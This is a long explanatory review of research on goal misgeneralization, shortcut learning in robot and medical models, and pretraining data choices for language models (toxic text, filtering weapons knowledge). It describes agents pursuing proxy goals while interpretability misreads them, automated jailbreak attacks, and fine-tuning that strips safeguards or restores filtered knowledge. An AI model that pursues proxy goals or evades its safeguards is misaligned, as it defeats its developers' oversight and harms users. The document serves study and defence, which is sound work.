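Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call an unintended goal, such as reaching the end of the level, a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every perfect way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a perfect way of pursuing the true goal, and distinguishing if at least one is not.

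Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, with rewards scaled so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training rarely finds the best possible agent. If it can stop at any agent within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, it can stop at one that pursues the proxy. For example, if 2% of the levels are distinguishing, the proxy agent's average loss is at most 0.02, so training that can stop at any agent within 0.03 of the best average can stop at this one. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

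Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured the share needed in three small maze games. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. A game in which the mouse collects keys to open chests also needed about 10%. In a third game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2% in CoinRun, so the threshold there could be lower. They also gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear in a maze game, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The share needed differed tenfold between similar games, so 2% should not be treated as a general rule.

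Developers can also make better use of the distinguishing levels they have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that replay the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so those levels come up more often. In the corner game, all of these methods worked with 1% distinguishing levels. But replay can't increase the share of levels that never occur. With no distinguishing levels, the mouse learned the right goal only if the method could create some by editing other levels. In the game with keys, ordinary training did better than one of the methods when that method had to estimate the best possible score from experience. The approach also relies on the reward being correct in the rare levels.

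All of this is easier when someone already suspects the proxy. Shah and colleagues point out how hard it is to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. The need to vary the coin's position is obvious once an agent has run past the coin, but any training set has many other constants, most of them probably harmless.

### Whether tracing would have given warning

Tracing might show developers which constant a model relies on, but CoinRun is a discouraging case. Hilton and colleagues' network had a readable coin feature, and attribution showed that this feature raised the value estimate. A developer could reasonably have concluded from this that the agent was seeking the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a forum post from the same project as the coin experiment, reports a test of that same network on levels with moved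 coins. The network also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

They also applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to the new levels. The coin generally no longer raised the agent's value estimate, and no feature seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. Several features mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They consider this part of the analysis inconclusive, but it suggests that "coin" was too specific a label for a feature that had been examined only with the coin in its usual place.

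Part of the problem is the arbitrary split of credit between the coin and the end wall. Another part is that the attribution explained the value estimate, which the trained agent doesn't use to choose its actions. The network computes the value and the action probabilities as separate outputs from shared layers, and training uses the value to improve the policy.

Langosco and colleagues showed that an agent's actions can diverge from its value estimates. They compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the value typically peaked just before the agent passed through it, so an agent that followed its value estimate would have stopped there or turned back. The agent kept going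 right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Because the agent was moving in a fixed direction while its value estimate depended on the wall, even a perfect explanation of that estimate would have given the wrong account of what the agent was doing.

When Langosco and colleagues used the gradient to find which pixels affected the agent's value estimate on the training levels, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. This might have made a careful developer suspicious. But the developer could just as easily have taken it as evidence that the agent understood the game, because a wall that always stands beside the coin is a good sign of reward.

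A better test would be to make the coin invisible on ordinary levels and count how many levels the agent still completes. If the number barely changes, the agent isn't using the coin, and the developer can learn this without guessing what it uses instead. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a related test of intention, which checks whether an agent changes course when the coin is directly in front of it. The standard agent carries on to the end of the level, while one trained with varied coin positions does not.

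Later work on a maze agent from the same project had a more mixed result: the agent used its internal representation of the cheese's position but still sometimes went to the corner instead. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained with cheese only in the top right corner region. In mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time, and was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese's position. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

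Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the agent. Subtracting a cheese direction from the activations made it seek the cheese less, and adding a direction for the top right corner made it go there more. The opposite edits could have corrected the agent's fault, but adding the cheese direction didn't change how often it went for the cheese, and subtracting the corner direction didn't make it avoid the corner. The researchers could often send the agent to a chosen place by changing just one of 32,768 activations, but moving the cheese there worked better. This suggests that the network had other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

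Armstrong and colleagues partly corrected the CoinRun agent by supplying the missing information. Their algorithm used unlabelled pictures from levels with moved coins to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person only has to choose between two pictures to settle which reward is right. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. Because the algorithm is proprietary, others cannot easily check how it found those two candidates among all the rules that fit the training levels.

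## Robots and scanners: when adding datasets adds shortcuts

The coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level because a single generator put it there. Developers who pool data from many laboratories or hospitals have a related problem. Each added source can add a shortcut, because it has its own fixed features, such as the camera position, and a model can use them to recognize the source and predict the most common answer there.

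This has happened in robotics. A generalist robot policy is a model that turns camera pictures and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers have trained several on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes that different groups gathered separately. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three of them to "put the spoon on the towel" in a simulator. That task comes from one of the collection's sub-datasets, but all three consistently went to pick up a coke, a task from a different sub-dataset.

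### Fragmented data

Xing and colleagues blame the low variety within each sub-dataset and the large differences between sub-datasets. Together these cause dataset fragmentation, in which the sub-datasets hardly overlap. To measure variety, the researchers converted the first picture of each episode into a list of features, turned the distance between any two pictures into a similarity between 0 and 1, and took the inverse of the average similarity. A set of identical pictures scores 1, and a set with an average similarity of 0.01 scores 100. The robot sub-datasets scored far lower than ordinary image collections. Even DROID, a newer robot dataset meant to be more varied, scored several orders of magnitude lower than those collections. Most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks overlap between sub-datasets.

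Xing and colleagues divide what the robot observes into task-relevant factors *u*, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors *v*, such as the camera angle. A shortcut becomes available when *u* and *v* are dependent in the training data, meaning that *p*(*u*,*v*) differs from *p*(*u*)*p*(*v*).

Suppose lab A films only "pick" from the left and lab B films only "push" from the right, in equal numbers. If task and camera side were independent, a quarter of the films would show picking from the left, but half of them do. Mutual information measures the dependence in bits:

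*I*(*u*,*v*) = Σ *p*(*u*,*v*) log₂ [*p*(*u*,*v*) / (*p*(*u*)*p*(*v*))].

Each of the two combinations that occur contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25), so the total is 1 bit. This means the camera side fully identifies which of the two equally common tasks was filmed, so a policy could ignore its instructions and always be right. Now suppose each lab records the other's task in 10% of its films without moving the camera. The usual pairings each make up 45% of the data and the unusual ones 5%, so the total is 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits. A policy that follows the camera now gets one training film in ten wrong, and it can reduce that error by learning to use the instruction.

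Xing and colleagues divide the mutual information by the average entropy of *u* and *v*, which measures their variety in bits. For two sub-datasets that share no tasks or camera angles, the result is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* is the sum of four entropies, those of *u* and *v* within each sub-dataset. If each lab has one task and one angle, *C* is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four tasks and four angles, all equally common, *C* is 8 and the result falls to a third. But the mutual information is still 1 bit, because the angle still identifies the lab and rules out half the tasks. Variety within separate sub-datasets makes the shortcut a smaller part of what there is to learn, but removing it requires overlap between them.

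They also derive an upper limit on the dependence that falls to zero when both sub-datasets cover all the same tasks and angles. This limit is wrong when the coverage is uneven. Suppose lab A shows picking in 90% of its films and, independently, uses the left camera in 90%, while both figures are 10% for lab B, again independently. Both labs cover every task and angle, so the limit is zero, but the pooled data have a dependence of 0.32 bits. To remove it, the labs would need to match either their proportions of tasks or their proportions of angles.

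### Simulated and real robots

Xing and colleagues tested both causes in a simulator where a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate. They paired one set of bowl positions with one range of camera angles, and a second set with a different range. They trained three models on the combined data, then tested them with the pairings swapped. The models were Diffusion Policy, which gets no instructions; MiniVLA, which gets instructions; and π₀, which had already trained on large robot datasets. With the most fragmented data, each model's success rate on the swapped pairings was zero. Widening the range of angles within each sub-dataset or moving the ranges closer together raised the rate above zero for all three. Adding bowl positions also helped MiniVLA and π₀, but not Diffusion Policy. The researchers chose angles around the point where behaviour changes, so these results don't show how large the effect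 would be in typical data.

When the researchers raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each of the ten tasks its own angle, MiniVLA's success rate on unfamiliar combinations dropped to zero. If the tasks are equally common, the camera angle gives 1 bit of information about the task with 2 angles and 3.3 bits with 10.

They then fine-tuned π₀ on a real arm with 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag, filmed by the right. Both bags were on the table every time. With the cameras swapped, the robot succeeded in 20% of trials. Human raters scored each trial from video, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for an unclear case and 0 for none, for an average of 0.6. After the researchers added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras, the success rate rose to 75% and the shortcut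 score fell to 0. They ran only ten trials per condition. They also report no comparison with the same number of extra demonstrations but no overlap, so the additional data alone may explain some of the gain.

The third object worked without breaking the original pairings, since the tissue bag still appeared only on the left. If all three objects were equally common, the camera side would provide 0.67 bits of information about the task, more than in the example where each lab records a few of the other's tasks. The number of bits therefore poorly predicts how strongly a policy will rely on a shortcut.

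Developers who can't collect new data can alter the images they have, which is called data augmentation. Xing and colleagues used an image model to redraw each film from the other camera's position. This raised the success rate from 20% to 55% and cut the shortcut score to 0.15. In another experiment, the robot had seen a banana only from the left, on a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right, with no tablecloth. Software cut out each fruit, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in its place, and the shortcut score fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. Both methods require someone to know already which factor to alter. The researchers haven't tried either method on a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment, or identified which shortcuts the policies trained on that dataset use.

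They also note that the developers of two leading policies, π₀.₅ and Gemini Robotics, largely avoided the collection and gathered data under controlled conditions instead. This fits their account, although the developers may have had other reasons.

### A second X-ray scanner

If the number of sources is a poor measure of breadth, a developer might try to calculate a better one from the data. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing diversity measures can identify the training set that will produce the best classifier. The researchers used 108,076 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital with two scanners, one made by Philips and the other by Imaging Dynamics, and trained models to detect a collapsed lung. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the condition above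 a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the average AUC of five models for each training set, all tested on images from both scanners and both sexes.

| Training set | Images | With a collapsed lung | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86,460 | 306 | 0.796 |
| Men only | 43,625 | 196 | 0.813 |
| Women only | 42,823 | 110 | 0.762 |
| Philips only | 43,047 | 270 | 0.652 |
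| Imaging Dynamics only | 43,413 | 36 | 0.546 |

Sourget and colleagues compared eight measures, five of which use the images. The Inception Score is high when a standard image-recognition network makes confident predictions spread over many categories. The Vendi Score, used in three versions, estimates how many different items a set effectively contains, so ten identical images score 1 and ten completely dissimilar ones score 10. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the network's features for the training set with those for a reference set. Two other measures use the wording and the meaning of the radiology reports, and the last uses metadata such as age, sex and scanner.

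The Vendi Score depends heavily on what counts as similar. It gives the full training set about 3 effectively different images when it compares pixels, 5 when it compares the network's features and 28 when it compares edge directions.

Apart from the FID, none of the image and metadata measures had a rank correlation above 0.4 with the AUC. The FID did better, but it compared the training images with the test images, so developers would need to have the test images already. The measure based on the meaning of the reports had the highest correlation, 0.8, although its values for the five training sets were identical to two decimal places. With only five sets to rank, a random order would reach at least 0.8 about 7% of the time. The study gives developers little reason to rely on any of these measures, but it is too small to rule them out. Sourget and colleagues also tried them on handwritten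 digits, but every model scored about 0.99, which left hardly any difference to predict.

Sourget and colleagues interviewed a radiology resident, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity. Training on both scanners looks much better than training on either one, with an AUC of 0.796 against 0.652 and 0.546. But when they scored the model trained on both separately on each scanner's images, its AUC was only 0.636 for Philips and 0.525 for Imaging Dynamics.

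A model that uses the scanner as a clue can do worse on each scanner's images than on the combined test set. The condition was about seven and a half times as common in the Philips training images (0.63%) as in the Imaging Dynamics ones (0.08%), so ranking every Philips image higher improves a model's score. In the test set, 74 of the 77 images with the condition (96%) came from the Philips scanner, compared with 49% of those without it. Ranking the images by scanner alone would therefore give an AUC of about 0.73. Much of the full model's apparent skill could come from recognizing the scanner.

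Sourget and colleagues found the problem by tracking the probability that the model gave to the right answer for each test image throughout training. Three images with a collapsed lung were especially hard, and all three came from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. Models trained only on Philips images did better on that scanner, with an AUC of 0.666 against 0.525, although their training data included no images from it. Sourget and colleagues conclude that data from a new scanner may not always make a model more robust. However, the evidence that the scanner served as a shortcut is much stronger than the evidence that the extra data did harm. Three positive images are far too few to establish harm, and the models trained on men from both scanners scored 0.693 on the same scanner.

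Other medical datasets contain similar clues. *SpurBreast* (2025) examined more than 100 patient, device and imaging features in a breast MRI dataset and identified the scanner's magnetic field strength and image orientation as the dominant misleading signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used tissue slides from two hospitals. The hospitals' images differ in colour, and the colour is correlated with cancer.

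### Encoders that register the camera

People can see the difference in colour between those slides, but models also pick up differences that people can't see. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 vision encoders, models that turn a picture into a list of features for other programs to use. They masked 95% of each photo to hide its content and trained a probe to name the camera's maker from nine options. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The probe was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match pictures to captions, and more than 30% of the time with some of them.

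To test whether this information interferes with recognizing content, they used 730 pairs of photos, each showing the same object or scene through a recent smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photo, an encoder had to find its partner among other photos. The encoders did worse when the wrong photos came from the same type of camera as the given photo than when they came from the other type. One encoder fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

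The same group looked for the cause in *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026). They attribute it to a correlation between a photo's subject and how it was taken. Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of land for sale. They made three training sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures each and varied the association between subject and camera settings (0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1). Networks trained on the set with the strongest association had the most interference in the paired-photo test and were the worst at recognizing content, while those trained on the set with the weakest association were the best at recognizing it. Because all three sets were the same size, this is better evidence that dependence matters than the robot trials or the X-rays are.

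In another experiment, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed a large set of labelled photos so that each category tended to have its own compression setting. Strengthening this link lowered the networks' accuracy on ordinary test photos but raised it on test photos with the same link. A developer who tested only on a random part of the recompressed data would have seen accuracy rise while the network got worse at recognizing what was in the picture.

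Augmentation helped here too. Randomly changing the colours of the training pictures, blurring them and turning some grey reduced the gap in the paired-photo test from 3.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 77.3% on ordinary photos but rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The probe still identified the camera's maker 21.4% of the time, down from 23.8%, so the network had become less dependent on the camera without losing much of the information about it.

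### What to measure instead

Developers can test whether an example's source reveals the answer by predicting the answer from the source alone and scoring that prediction the same way as the model. Counting examples or sources can't show this. For the X-rays, this baseline scored 0.73, which makes the full model's 0.796 far less impressive. Mutual information would have made the problem look negligible, because the condition is so rare that the scanner provides only about 0.002 bits of information about it. Calculating the baseline requires only a record of where each example came from, not access to the model, and the method works just as well for camera angles or dates.

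For robots, the corresponding baseline is a policy that never receives the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that such a policy reached a training error of 0.13, close to the 0.08 of a policy with instructions, even though the training data covered diverse scenes. It then failed almost all of its trials in simulated scenes that looked different. The failure has several possible causes, because the new scenes changed other things besides how useful the instruction was. But the small gap in training error shows how little the policies needed the instruction to fit the data.

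Developers should also test the model separately on each source and on combinations that are rare in training. *MIMM-X* (Fay et al., 2025) uses three test sets for medical images: one with the same misleading correlation as the training data, one with the correlation reversed and one without it. A model that does well only on the first has learned the shortcut. Each set needs enough positive cases to give a reliable score, and three X-rays are too few. For robots, there are too many factors to test every combination. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that policies are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background texture, so developers could test viewpoint and starting positions first.

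A high success rate may only mean that a policy is using its shortcut more consistently. *PerturBot* (2026) therefore proposes a measure that requires the robot's action to stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes and to change when the relevant evidence does. Without the second requirement, a policy that always made the same movement would get a perfect score.

The controlled experiments support measuring dependence, since changing it altered the models' behaviour even when the amount of data stayed the same. There is much less evidence that these checks would help a developer choose between real datasets. None of these studies used them to select sources and then studied the resulting system in use. Developers can also check only the factors that somebody recorded. The X-ray collection names each scanner's manufacturer but not the software that reconstructed the image. That software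 can differ between two devices from the same manufacturer and, according to the radiology resident, changes how the image looks.

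## A language model pretrained on toxic text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers commonly filter out insults and slurs beforehand so that the model won't reproduce them. Filtering also narrows the training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing this text makes a model harder to correct later. They trained models on varying amounts of toxic text and found that those trained on more of it were ruder at first but easier to detoxify.

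If that result holds, it connects broad data to successful repair, whereas editing the game-playing agents' features had not made them play better.

### Entanglement

A network usually has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap, as the grass and daylight directions did in the cow example. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature *i*, whose direction is the unit vector *vᵢ*, as its largest overlap with any other feature:

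*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all *j* ≠ *i*.

If the only two features are grass, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and daylight, with direction (1, 0, 0), each has an entanglement of 0.6. Removing one unit of grass then shifts daylight by 0.6, compared with 0.1 if the entanglement were 0.1. The measure uses absolute values because steering along one direction disturbs an opposite direction as much as a matching one.

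To see how entanglement depends on the training data, the researchers trained tiny language models on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produced four distinct sequences, so a model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, and at least one feature had to have an entanglement of √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43 or more. The researchers made one source rarer than the others, by varying amounts, and trained ten models on each mixture. The rare source's features were more entangled than the rest, and the difference nearly disappeared as the source became more common. Even then, entanglement was around 0.8, so common features still overlapped.

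A model that has rarely seen toxic text might likewise represent toxicity along directions it mainly uses for other concepts. Steering it away from toxicity would then also disrupt its representations of those concepts.

### Models trained with and without 4chan

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The clean text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an online forum known for unrestricted discussion. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained two models on each mixture. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They chose a deliberately high maximum of 25% to be sure of passing the best share.

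The toxic text did little harm to general ability. Average scores on eight standard tests stayed between 51% and 52%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained on the same number of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so the exam could show only a small loss of ability in models this weak.

The researchers then trained probes to detect toxicity in 8,960 texts that people had rated. They trained one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The gain was small, but the toxic-data model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters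 because steering relies on the most accurate heads. The researchers also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. About 11 of the 50 were toxic words in the toxic-data model, compared with 6 in the clean one.

Neither check measures entanglement. A probe can become more accurate while its direction overlaps with other features as much as before. The evidence that training on toxic text separates toxicity from other features in a real language model is therefore indirect, and the practical case for it depends on the results of the researchers' attempts to remove toxicity.

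### Toxicity before and after correction

The researchers mainly used inference-time intervention, a form of steering that acts only on selected heads, here 30. They gave each model 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic endings. An automatic tool, Perspective API, scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100. The researchers measured damage to general ability by the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model gives less probability to the words that actually follow.

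The table compares the clean model with the one trained on data that was 10% 4chan. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
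| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

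The best evidence for including toxic text in pretraining data comes from weak steering. It raised the loss by 0.03 in both models, but it lowered the ToxiGen score by 33 points in the model trained on toxic data and by only 5 points in the clean model.

The advantage shrinks as steering gets stronger. On RealToxicityPrompts, the clean model under strong steering had a toxicity score of 13.3 and a loss of 2.88, about as good as the toxic-data model's 14.3 and 2.85 under medium steering. Li and colleagues write that their weakly steered model outperforms all the baselines in detoxification. On this test, however, the strongly steered clean model was less toxic, with a higher loss.

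Strong steering also raised the toxic-data model's loss substantially, from 2.62 to 3.23. This is roughly equivalent to going from choosing among 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among 25. The same setting raised the clean model's loss by less than half as much. If toxicity were simply less entangled in the toxic-data model, steering should have damaged that model less than the clean one. The same setting may move the two models' activations by different amounts, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it leaves it unproven.

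The benefit also depends on the method of correction. DPO worked much better on the toxic-data model than on the clean one, while supervised fine-tuning worked only slightly better. The researchers also attacked both models with software that searches for wording to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, 80% of attacks on the clean model and 82% on the toxic-data model succeeded. Strong steering cut these rates to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 prompts, the gap between the two steered models is 15 successful attacks, which could be due to chance.

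Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text increased to 10%, then rose, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model. With DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest at 15% and higher at 20%. Li and colleagues don't know why too much toxic text reduces steerability, and they advise developers to find the right share by experiment. They chose 10% for the main comparison because it gave the best results after steering, so its results are probably slightly better than they would be on fresh tests.

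4chan differs from C4 in style as well as toxicity, since its posts are informal and people write them in reply to one another. The study has no model trained on the same amount of harmless forum text, so part of the improvement might come from adding a new style of writing. The result is still striking for such a crude intervention, but it comes from one toxic source and one small model design.

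### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Some developers filter text for a different reason, to keep a model from learning facts that could help someone build a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this filtering for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining.

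They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 biology papers. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. Another version sent the final stage's flagged documents to a classifier and removed only 4.96% of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

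The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed items that three other models could answer without seeing the question. They also made a version in which the model scores each answer separately, without comparing it with the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, as intended. Their general knowledge did not appear to decline.

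The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles also quickly undid those safeguards, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

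Filtering training data cannot keep a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a later training method that scrambles activations on chosen topics, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology to the training data, which often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

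*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which had a much smaller effect. The researchers filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, while harmless abilities showed no significant drop. The results depended heavily on the choice of filter. One classifier performed best on test documents written by a language model, but when the researchers used it to double-check another filter's decisions on real text, the resulting model answered slightly more weapons questions correctly than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones, so a filter can itself fail outside its training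 distribution.

Developers can also filter out individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. A model trained on unfiltered data could match the largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Removing tokens slightly reduced knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

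### When to include and when to filter

These results seem to conflict with the 4chan experiment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of what the developer wants to prevent. Toxicity is a way of behaving that needs no precise knowledge, since a model can build an insult from ordinary words. A laboratory procedure consists of precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, so removing that part can leave a gap in what the model knows. They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by applying both approaches to both kinds of problem in the same models.

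Other evidence is consistent with this. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues built a 1.7-billion-parameter model using a filter for harmful text and several other measures. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from that project and found that they weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

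A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Those pretrained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as those pretrained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The researchers' explanation is that the model only has to tell unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. That method doesn't work for toxicity because the words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless text, so the model needs examples of both uses to learn the difference.

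However, filtering gives developers only coarse control over which questions a model refuses. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other. Filtering whole documents worked badly even for the simpler task of refusing only medical questions, as those models refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

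A developer can therefore start by asking whether the harm depends on facts that the model couldn't easily work out or look up. If it does, as with a method for making a pathogen more infectious, the developer has a good reason to leave the text out. If the model has to recognize behaviour such as abuse or prejudice and respond with judgement, it needs examples in its training data. Fraud probably belongs with abuse, since a model trained without scam emails could still write persuasive emails.

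Developers have options besides keeping or deleting harmful text. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful passages to explain their context, added examples of refusals and tagged unsafe text. Together with the filter, these measures cut the share of successful attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's behaviour more than only removing discussion of misbehaving AI. This result supports adding text over filtering alone, but the added text described good behaviour, so the study didn't test whether bad examples help.

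*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports deleting toxic text. Dropping all the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the training text, significantly reduced bias in small models and slightly harmed their performance. In a control of the kind that the 4chan study lacks, dropping the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but did not reduce bias as much. Rewriting the toxic sentences instead slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), rewriting worked better, substantially reducing toxicity with a negligible effect on later tasks. Neither result contradicts Li and colleagues, whose clean model was also less toxic until they tried to correct it.

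### The cost to breadth, and untested scale

Filters that target harm also remove text that developers would want to keep. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, collected filtering methods from 55 technical reports on language models and tested their effect on groups vulnerable to discrimination. The filters reduced harmful content but also made these groups more underrepresented in the data. A model trained on the filtered data would have fewer ordinary examples of these groups to counter whatever prejudice remained.

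*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that models trained on unfiltered web text outperformed those trained on any filtered version when both the model and the number of training steps were large enough. The filters targeted low-quality text, so the study doesn't measure safety, but it suggests that narrow data hurts large models more than small ones, and that junk hurts them less.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 4chan experiment on a model as large as those companies deploy. Among filtering experiments with published model sizes, the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as medium-sized. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which one filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and warns that success may depend on details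 of implementation. Developers filter their data, but none of the public statements that O'Brien and colleagues reviewed gave precise details of what the filters removed or how well they worked.

The 4chan experiment also leaves open whether the share of toxic text matters or the amount. The largest mixture contained about 5.6 billion tokens of toxic text. If the toxic text that got through a company's filter made up 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus, the model would train on 10 billion toxic tokens. If the amount is what matters, a large model may learn a clear toxicity feature from the text the filter misses, and adding more would help little. If the share matters, the filtered model could have the same problem as the small clean model.

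## Tracing a language model's answers to its training documents

Training data attribution starts from an answer that a trained model gave and looks for the training documents that led to it. If this worked well, a developer could trace a fault to its source documents, remove them and retrain. Developers who filter text before training, by contrast, have to guess which documents will cause trouble.

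Researchers usually define a document's effect on an answer as how much the answer's probability would have changed if the model had trained without the document, or if the document had had more weight in training. Retraining a large model once for each document is infeasible, so researchers estimate this change with influence functions, which need only the finished model.

### The influence function

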